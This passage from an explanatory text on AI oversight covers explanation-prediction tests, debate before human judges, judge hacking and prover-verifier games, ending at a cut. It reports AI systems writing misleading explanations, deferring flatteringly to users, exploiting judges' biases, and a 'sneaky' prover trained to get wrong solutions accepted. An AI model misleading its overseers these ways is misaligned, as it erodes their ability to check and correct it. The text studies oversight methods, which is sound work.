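Prediction tests avoid the need to know what happened inside the network. They measure an explanation's *simulatability*, which is how well it lets someone predict what the system will do on new inputs. Mayne and colleagues ran the test in four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. It might predict, for example, whether an employee with a certain age, salary and commute is likely to leave the company.
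2. The researchers choose a similar question in which one or two details differ.
3. A second AI model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the changed question. It predicts how the first model will answer the changed question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the changed question, and the researchers compare both predictions with that answer.

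The prediction without the explanation matters because a predictor can often guess. If it already guesses well, an explanation can add only a little, so Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. They call the result *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. They improved by 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%, meaning that the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect predictions, 0 would mean that the explanations made no difference, and a negative value would mean that they made predictions worse.

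The result depends heavily on how researchers change the question. Mayne and colleagues use an example from earlier work, in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would mainly test whether the predictor knows what the model believes about dollar bills. Another method, inserting random words, can produce questions that make no sense. Mayne and colleagues instead took their changed questions from real records about patients, employees, incomes and bank customers, plus a set of moral dilemmas. That gave them 7,000 pairs of questions, each with two possible answers.

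Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models with five predictors. Each model's explanations improved predictions on average, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. The last column below gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
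|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explain themselves badly, but above a modest size, explanations don't improve as models become more capable. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had the highest NSG. Scores also varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes records to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, one mid-sized Gemma model's explanations had an NSG of −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without them.

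Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor who knew each model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so randomness explains only part of their shortfall from 100%.

The researchers also looked for signs that models were hiding prejudice. In the income questions, changing a person's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changing their sex, race or age did not. This is better explained by models having trouble putting relevant considerations into words than by models concealing embarrassing ones. But it may not hold beyond the income questions, because in the moral dilemmas GPT-5.2 changed its answer when the men and women swapped places.

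Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model, and found signs that its explanations became more faithful in the later stages of training, after it had learned to predict ordinary text. This is evidence against the idea that approval training makes explanations steadily less faithful. However, the study did not isolate the effect of approval, so it provides little evidence about RLHF in particular.

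### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation could help a predictor even if it contains no information about how the model reached its answer. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
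|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanations did better in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks. That seems right, but the other model's explanations supplied between 88% and 95% of the benefit. An explainer can therefore achieve most of the NSG without any information about how the original model reached its answer.

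Models may weigh symptoms and salaries in similar ways, so that one model's reasons fit another's decisions. Such an explanation can be accurate, but only because the two models happen to agree. Explanations may also correct the predictors' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. When the first model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as useful information, but a text that merely made the original answer look well supported could have some of the same effect. The two-to-four-point difference between a model's own explanations and another model's is better evidence of faithfulness than the full NSG.

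The score also depends on which model is predicting. The two strongest predictors were more accurate without explanations and improved by only about 5 points with them, while the other three improved by 11 or 12. The NSG is about 24% when GPT-5 mini, one of the two strongest, is the predictor, compared with 34% for Qwen3-32B.

### When people make the predictions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 volunteers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question that called for some general knowledge, along with GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They made this prediction first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

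Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 when they saw explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. Follow-up questions that overturned an assumption in the original were especially hard. Participants predicted 36% of those answers correctly without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

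Hong and Roth describe the explanations as helpful, and their participants' notes show how the explanations sometimes helped. When an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, participants could use it to predict the model's answer. One explanation mentioned that American schools offer free lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would say few pupils are guaranteed one. But some participants changed a correct prediction after relying on a plausible detail that did not determine the model's answer to the follow-up question. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so the participant assumed that the model would judge police work dangerous.

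AI judges benefited much more from the same kinds of explanation than people did. The weaker of two AI judges improved by about 30 points and the stronger by about 15. Part of this improvement may reflect how often they were willing to guess, since they first had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all. On the questions people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the human only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps an AI predictor may therefore do little for a person. Mayne and colleagues used only AI predictors, so their results may not hold for people. The two studies also used different questions and models, so the gap between an NSG of 5% and one of 35% doesn't measure the difference between human and AI predictors.

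Short explanations that GPT-4 and the other models wrote after answering improved the AI judges' predictions about as much as the full reasoning the models wrote beforehand. The weaker judge gained 31.5 points from the explanations and 30.2 from the reasoning, and the stronger judge gained 15.6 and 14.9.

The increase in confidence is the more worrying result for human readers. Participants became much surer that they knew how the model would behave, but barely better at predicting it. Someone who relies on an explanation to decide when to overrule an AI could also overestimate how well they can predict its behavior.

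### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Developers can also train a model on how well its explanations support predictions. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training*, Hase and Potts did this with the hint questions. An AI reader, the simulator, used a model's reasoning to predict how the model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

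On the sentence questions, the AI reader caught 87% of hint-driven answers, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. In the earlier calculation, this would lower the share of hint-driven answers among those the reader passes from 33% to about 7%. The improvement carried over to hints the model had not seen in training. Simply asking models for complete or faithful reasoning was much less effective, though telling one of them exactly how the test worked helped somewhat.

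In one question, a woman ate a donut her husband had been saving, and the user added that they didn't think it was wrong. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and agreed with the user. After training, it reasoned that most people would find the act unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and agreed with the user. Its answer was as deferential as before, but readers could now see from its reasoning that it was following the user's view.

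RLHF rewards an explanation if a person or a reward model likes it. Here the reward depended on whether the simulator correctly predicted the model's behaviour from the explanation, so a convincing explanation that led to a wrong prediction counted against the model. This guards against misleading explanations only for the kinds of influence that the changed questions test.

The method's benefits can be narrow. With more varied questions instead of hints, prediction accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, the improvement came from answers becoming easier to predict even without the reasoning. Models that had learned to report hints did not explain themselves better on the varied questions. The method also largely failed with hints *against* an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Hase and Potts measured detection with a score that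 combines the share of affected answers caught and the share of unaffected answers correctly passed. This score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

### What a good score leaves open

Prediction tests compare a prediction with the model's answer, not with the correct answer. A faithful explanation can therefore get a perfect score even when the model's answer is wrong, as it might be for the heart patient with normal readings.

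The same feature makes the test useful where nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can measure whether an explanation predicts a model's economic forecasts without waiting to learn whether the forecasts come true. But they need answers that are easy to compare, such as yes or no. Mayne and colleagues describe extending the test to free text as an open problem, and it is hard to say what would count as correctly predicting a long proof.

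Predicting a model's answers also can't distinguish between two methods that give the same answers. Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 would pass this test on any sum the model gets right. Only a wrong answer or a look inside the network could reveal the difference.

A larger gap concerns models that have a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary questions that gave models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor through its reasoning text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

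Tests can miss rare errors even when the model has no such incentive. If an explanation is wrong for 1% of similar cases, a test on 50 randomly chosen cases would miss the problem about 60% of the time, and a test on 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. Mayne and colleagues drew their changed questions from existing records, so the questions are realistic but seldom include unusual combinations. Yet a doctor may most need to know how a diagnostic system treats a patient with one of those combinations. To find out, someone has to suspect which combination matters and test it on purpose.

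## Debate before human judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI search for errors in an explanation. This AI is as capable as the one giving the explanation and is rewarded for convincing the judge that the explanation is wrong.

### How the game works

Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because one system wins only if the other loses, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

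Irving and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the exchange had stopped one step earlier, the judge would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each system raises the one objection it predicts will matter most.

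The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system does best by giving the right answer and defending it honestly. But if a lie is short and refuting it takes a long explanation that the judge can't follow, the game rewards lying.

A small game shows why lying might be hard in a debate. Two people see a photograph of a cat, and a judge who can't see it has to decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. Each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit this, so he says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that a blade of grass would have more green just above or below that spot. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, which the opponent also knows. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult, though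 they acknowledged that a moral question might go differently.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, warned that the claim might fail for statements that are hard to fact-check, and that human judges might judge badly when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

### What a weak judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, whose running time can grow no faster than a power of the question's length. The debaters have no such limit. The table shows which problems H can settle if the debaters play as well as possible.

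| Set-up | What H evaluates | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | H(q) | P: problems a fast program can solve |
| One adviser | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: problems whose solutions a fast program can check |
| One statement and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, which includes NP |
| Debate whose length grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE: problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long they take |

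The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". With one statement and one reply, an answer stands if there is a statement *x* that the judge, H, accepts whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE contains many problems outside NP. If they are right, adding an opponent would let the same judge settle questions that the judge could not settle with a single adviser.

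For example, suppose a debater claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. A judge who can test only one number at a time would need about a thousand tests to check the claim. Instead, the judge asks the debater how many of these primes are below 512 and how many are above. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if the debater's two counts add up to 173, at least one is wrong. The opponent points to a wrong one, and the debater then gives a count for each half of that range. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range a thousand times as large would need only about ten more splits.

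This works because the judge makes no mistake on the final test and the opponent always finds a wrong half. Later theory also assumes that the judge is reliable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the debaters and the judge can consult. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

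In their first formal experiment, the judge was a program trained to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a lying one each named a digit, then took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, but the judge's task was easier because it only had to choose between the two named digits. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

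### One adviser as the comparison

People might do better after a debate simply because they have read some facts about the subject. To find out what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Consultancy resembles the ordinary case in which one AI explains something to one reader. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also treat it as a stand-in for the feedback used in RLHF. The consultant is usually assigned the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%.

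The early human studies had conflicting results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Both studies used the same collection of questions, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

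*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and made them more persuasive, partly by choosing each argument from 16 drafts. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, with human judges reaching up to 88% accuracy. In the earlier calculation, a lone explainer choosing from 16 drafts made the reader's acceptance almost worthless. In these debates, both sides could choose from several drafts, and the side with the right answer seems to have benefited more.

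In both Michael's and Khan's experiments, the debaters could read the story that the questions were about, but the judges could not. Debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, which the judge could trust were really in the story. They could still quote selectively, but a line they invented would not be verified.

Irving and colleagues had suggested hiding information from the judge as a substitute for debaters who think better than people. They had also warned that debate works only if debaters can't falsify the evidence they reveal. For example, two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. But hiding information leaves out much of the difficulty of judging debaters who think better than people. A quotation can settle what happened in a story, while a doctor and an AI may agree on every test result and still disagree about what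 the results mean.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with opposed beliefs about COVID-19. From 650 candidates they chose 34 who held mainstream views and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether claims were true or false; one claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, working from reference sources. Judges answered before and after each three-round session and could ask questions during it.

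Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions. The study also gives separate results for consultants who were right and those who were wrong, so we can calculate likelihood ratios. The judge accepts an answer by siding with the consultant in consultancy, or by choosing one of the two answers in a debate.

| Set-up | Correct answers accepted, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Likelihood ratio, before and after |
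|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 62% → 84% | 39% → 63% | 1.58 → 1.34 |
| Debate | 63% → 70% | 37% → 30% | 1.72 → 2.34 |

The consultant persuaded judges to accept whichever answer it defended. It increased acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than acceptance of right ones, so a judge's agreement with the consultant was weaker evidence that an answer was right than the judge's own first guess had been. Debate increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

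This difference can be hard to see when the consultant is usually right. If a consultant were right in 90% of cases and judges followed it at the rates in the table, their final answers would be right about 79% of the time, compared with the 70% they achieved after debates. But a judge's acceptance would raise the chance that the AI's answer is right only from 90% to about 92%, while acceptance after a debate would raise it to 95%.

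Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% accuracy after debates and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics improved with both, to 69.0% and 64.3%, and the difference between those figures could be chance. Sceptics had begun almost as accurate as the others, so their general views hadn't misled them much on these particular claims. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, and a statistical model that allowed for this found no clear evidence that debate's advantage differed between the two groups.

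### Debate without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue from its own knowledge, with no hidden text, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They recruited judges online and kept 507 responses across five experiments. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

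Each judge chose between two statements, then read three rounds of argument and chose again. Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. Confidence rose in both groups, but it rose more in consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The comparison with consultancy is less clear than it looks from the headline figures, because the two groups started ten points apart. The difference in final scores, 53 correct out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy, could be due to chance. The changes within each group are stronger evidence for debate. In the debates, 19 judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one and only 4 switched from right to wrong. In consultancy, 16 switched to a right answer and 18 to a wrong one.

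These counts also show where the benefit came from. The table combines them with equivalent figures from Rahman and colleagues, calculated from that study's accuracies and switching rates.

| Study and set-up | Initially right judges who ended up wrong | Initially wrong judges who ended up right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
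| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |

Debate helped because far fewer judges abandoned right answers than under consultancy. It did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges in either study. A lone adviser can talk someone out of a true belief, as GPT-4.5 often did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but an opponent gives that person a reason to keep it.

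The rules may have made lying harder than usual. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Carro and colleagues required the false side to argue throughout that nobody had built reliable supersonic aircraft. Its opponent could refute this by mentioning Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. A debater free to choose its own lie would have admitted that Concorde existed and misdescribed the American policy.

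The questions were also hard for the judges because they concerned unfamiliar facts, but they didn't require long chains of reasoning. No outside experts checked the statements. Another 89 judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of reading a debate carries over to related claims, but this result is too uncertain to show that.

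Judges' confidence after a debate was somewhat informative about whether they were right. In the debate and human-discussion experiments, 61.3% of judges were right after reading the debate. Among those who were at least 85% confident, who gave about a quarter of the verdicts, 75% were right. Rahman and colleagues also found that judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, although they were overconfident after both.

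### When style moves the verdict

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told one side to exploit the judge's biases, which neither side had been told to do in the experiments above. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had the same evidence. The judges hadn't read the story, so they depended on what the debaters told them.

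Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: making them longer, adding technical or legal jargon, using logical fallacies, or placing information so that early impressions would influence how readers judged the rest. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate and decided who was guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

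The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. So the experiment gives reasonable evidence that such techniques work as a group but doesn't show which ones work. The longer arguments included an extra reason, so lengthening changed the content as well as the style.

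Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and changed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged. In a real debate, an opponent could point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, but here the opponent's speeches answered the original version, which the human judges never saw. The result shows that the techniques can work when nobody challenges them, but Liu and colleagues did not test how much a good opponent could counter them.

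Only about 30% of participants identified which side had used one of the techniques, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48%, against 63%). Recognising a trick may help people resist it, but people who already found an argument unconvincing may also have been quicker to call it biased. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards such evidence, perhaps with a checklist, but they haven't tested this.

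They also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this difference. That side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the same difference would appear if the first pair of stories were easier to judge.

### Why both results can be true

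The experiments in the two 2026 papers measured different things, although the papers' titles seem to contradict each other. Carro and colleagues measured whether judges became more accurate after reading a debate. Liu and colleagues measured whether changing one side's arguments affected the verdict. Because they didn't ask for a verdict before the debate or include a consultancy group, we can't tell from their experiment whether debate helped.

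Suppose the correct side wins 57.6% of debates, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, and a persuasive style adds 8.6 points for whichever side uses it. The two figures come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration.

| Who uses the style | Right side wins | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 57.6% | 1.36 |
| Only the right side | 66.2% | 1.96 |
| Only the wrong side | 49.0% | 0.96 |
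| One side, chosen by a coin toss | 57.6% | 1.36 |

If the style is equally likely to appear on either side, it changes individual verdicts but not average accuracy. Debate then helps on average, as Carro and colleagues found, while style still affects verdicts, as Liu and colleagues found. If the style appears more often with wrong answers, it lowers accuracy, and in the table it removes the whole advantage of being right.

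In this illustration, being right raised a side's chance of winning from 50% to 57.6%, a slightly smaller increase than the style produced. A developer who rewarded debaters for winning would therefore reward the style about as strongly as the truth. The reward would favor truth more with the COVID-19 judges, for whom being right added 20 points.

Debaters trained against each other would probably both learn the style, and its effects might cancel out, but only if it helps right and wrong answers equally. Jargon might do more for a weak argument, because it hides gaps that a strong argument doesn't have. Liu and colleagues estimated a single effect for both sides, so their main result doesn't show whether one side benefits more.

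Average accuracy over assigned arguments is not enough to judge a form of debate. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring the accuracy of the most persuasive answer instead. This suits debaters that choose what to argue, since a system rewarded for winning will look for the most persuasive answer. If that answer is false, judges will probably be misled, even if the correct side wins most typical debates.

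### Juries instead of single judges

Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. One possible defence is to use several judges. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote in their original proposal, partly because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

Adding judges makes a majority vote more accurate if they make separate mistakes and each is more likely to be right than wrong. When each judge has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time with three judges and 79% with 15. But if a debater has found an argument that leaves each judge with only a 40% chance, adding judges makes the vote less accurate, and the majority is right 35% of the time with three judges and 21% with 15.

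In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make the theoretical case for diverse juries. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and a jury whose members have different weaknesses may reduce the risk. For example, suppose jargon leaves one judge with a 40% chance of being right but doesn't affect two others, who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 66% of the time, compared with 35% for three judges who all have the first one's weakness. To win over a diverse jury, a dishonest debater has to mislead two judges with different weaknesses, and an argument that works on one may put off another.

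After their experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of juries before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

Shared errors were a danger in these groups too. Where most members had begun with the false general belief, the debate raised the weighted vote's accuracy from 19.4% to only 44.4%. Where most had begun with the true belief, accuracy also rose, to 86.1%.

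Discussion among the judges did not measurably improve their accuracy. In separate sessions, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. None of these judges could demonstrate the right answer to the others the way someone who has solved Mercier and Sperber's card puzzle can.

The sign that wrong positions may persuade better comes from panels of AI judges, not people. Carro and colleagues told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from the true general belief and others from the false one, then had them discuss a debate in groups of three. When copies given the true belief were in the minority, they gave up a right answer in 25.8% of cases. When copies given the false belief were in the minority, they adopted the right answer in 17.7%. The pattern reversed when the researchers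 mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas. The rates were then 18.7% for giving up a right answer and 25.8% for adopting one.

This is weak evidence that falsehood has an advantage. In the identical panels, the difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The copies with the false belief may also have stuck to their instructions more firmly. Most of the changes in answers look like conformity, since judges in the minority switched about three times as often as those in the majority.

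The mixed panels offer some support for diversity. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of identical panels of seven fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the mixed panels varied in both model and persona, so it isn't clear which made the difference, and Carro and colleagues did not compare diverse and similar juries of people. Their debaters also argued fixed positions without knowing what the judges believed, so the study did not test the attack that diverse juries are supposed to resist, in which a debater looks for a weakness that the whole jury shares.

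## Training explanations to survive a checker

Researchers have tried to stop models from learning to exploit a judge's weaknesses by adding a better checker or an opponent to the training, so that an explanation earns a reward only if it withstands scrutiny. Nearly all of this work uses AI judges, because people can't give verdicts fast enough.

### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics without a checker, rewarding it only for right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The solutions had lost *legibility*,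 which is how easily a reader can check an output for errors.

Their remedy is a game between a large model, the *prover*, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, which scores how likely each solution is to be right. The game aims at two properties:

- *Completeness*: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

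A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer from a prover of the same kind as the helpful one. The definition is limited to these provers because they are the models whose answers people would rely on. No neural network is perfectly reliable as a prover or a verifier, so Kirchner and colleagues look for a prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that a limited set of attacks rarely fools.

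The training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using problems whose answers the researchers already know.
2. The prover trains against that verifier. A prompt tells it at random to be helpful or *sneaky*. In the helpful role it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
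3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models then return to their original state for the next round.

Let *v* be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Let *q* be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise. In theory the reward *r* has to meet two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

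r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

The first condition means that a solution that doesn't fit the role can't make up for it by being persuasive. The second means that when two solutions both fit the role, the more convincing one gets a higher reward. RLHF is closer to r = v, which rewards only persuasiveness and so breaks the first condition.

In the game, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when this game is in equilibrium. The proof assumes that provers can write any solution, which real models can't do, and training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

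The reward that worked best in practice also broke the first condition. It gives −1 to any solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average, whether or not the solution is correct. A more convincing solution gains its score if it fits the prover's role and loses that amount if it doesn't. A reward that put fitting the role ahead of being convincing did worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

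### What people could check

Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors to test whether solutions written for a small verifier are also easier for people to check. The contractors gave 15,983 verdicts, with 45 seconds for each, and every contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Over successive rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and far more of them were right.

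The contractors also saw the helpful prover's wrong solutions, so a greater willingness to accept any solution can't explain the improvement. But the test left out the easiest and hardest problems, the roughly one-third on which the model's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong.

The evidence for the sneaky prover is much weaker. In an earlier pilot, 10 contractors with a minute per solution caught fewer of its errors in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

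The sneaky prover's errors can be subtle. In one late-round problem, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The right figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. The rest of the solution is correct, so a reader who doesn't redo the division will miss the mistake. Another late-round solution also scored well with the verifier, even though it claims that November has 11 days.

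The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for being right, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They think their experiment may overstate it, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. One model could instead solve the problem without having to explain it, and a second could turn the result into a readable argument.

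That solution would give up faithfulness, since the second model's argument could be a rationalization even if every step were valid. Kirchner and colleagues accept this because they want readers to be able to check a solution however it was produced. That tradeoff is reasonable for a mathematical proof but worse for a medical recommendation, where a reader often can't check the conclusion from the argument alone and needs to know what the recommendation depended on.

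The verifier became harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack it, the provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. They also had the verifier score sets of solutions, half right and half wrong. The solution it scored as most convincing was right more often in later rounds.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover produced pages of filler about introducing "useful notations". When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Poor tuning may explain some of this. But if a verifier can be too weak for the method to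 work, a person reading the work of a much stronger system could be too.

This was an early result on a single set of easy problems, and training both models required known answers. Hase and Potts avoided this by rewarding reasoning for predicting the model's behaviour rather than for being right. Later work on debate still aims for correctness but tries to train without known answers.

### A critic and a frozen judge

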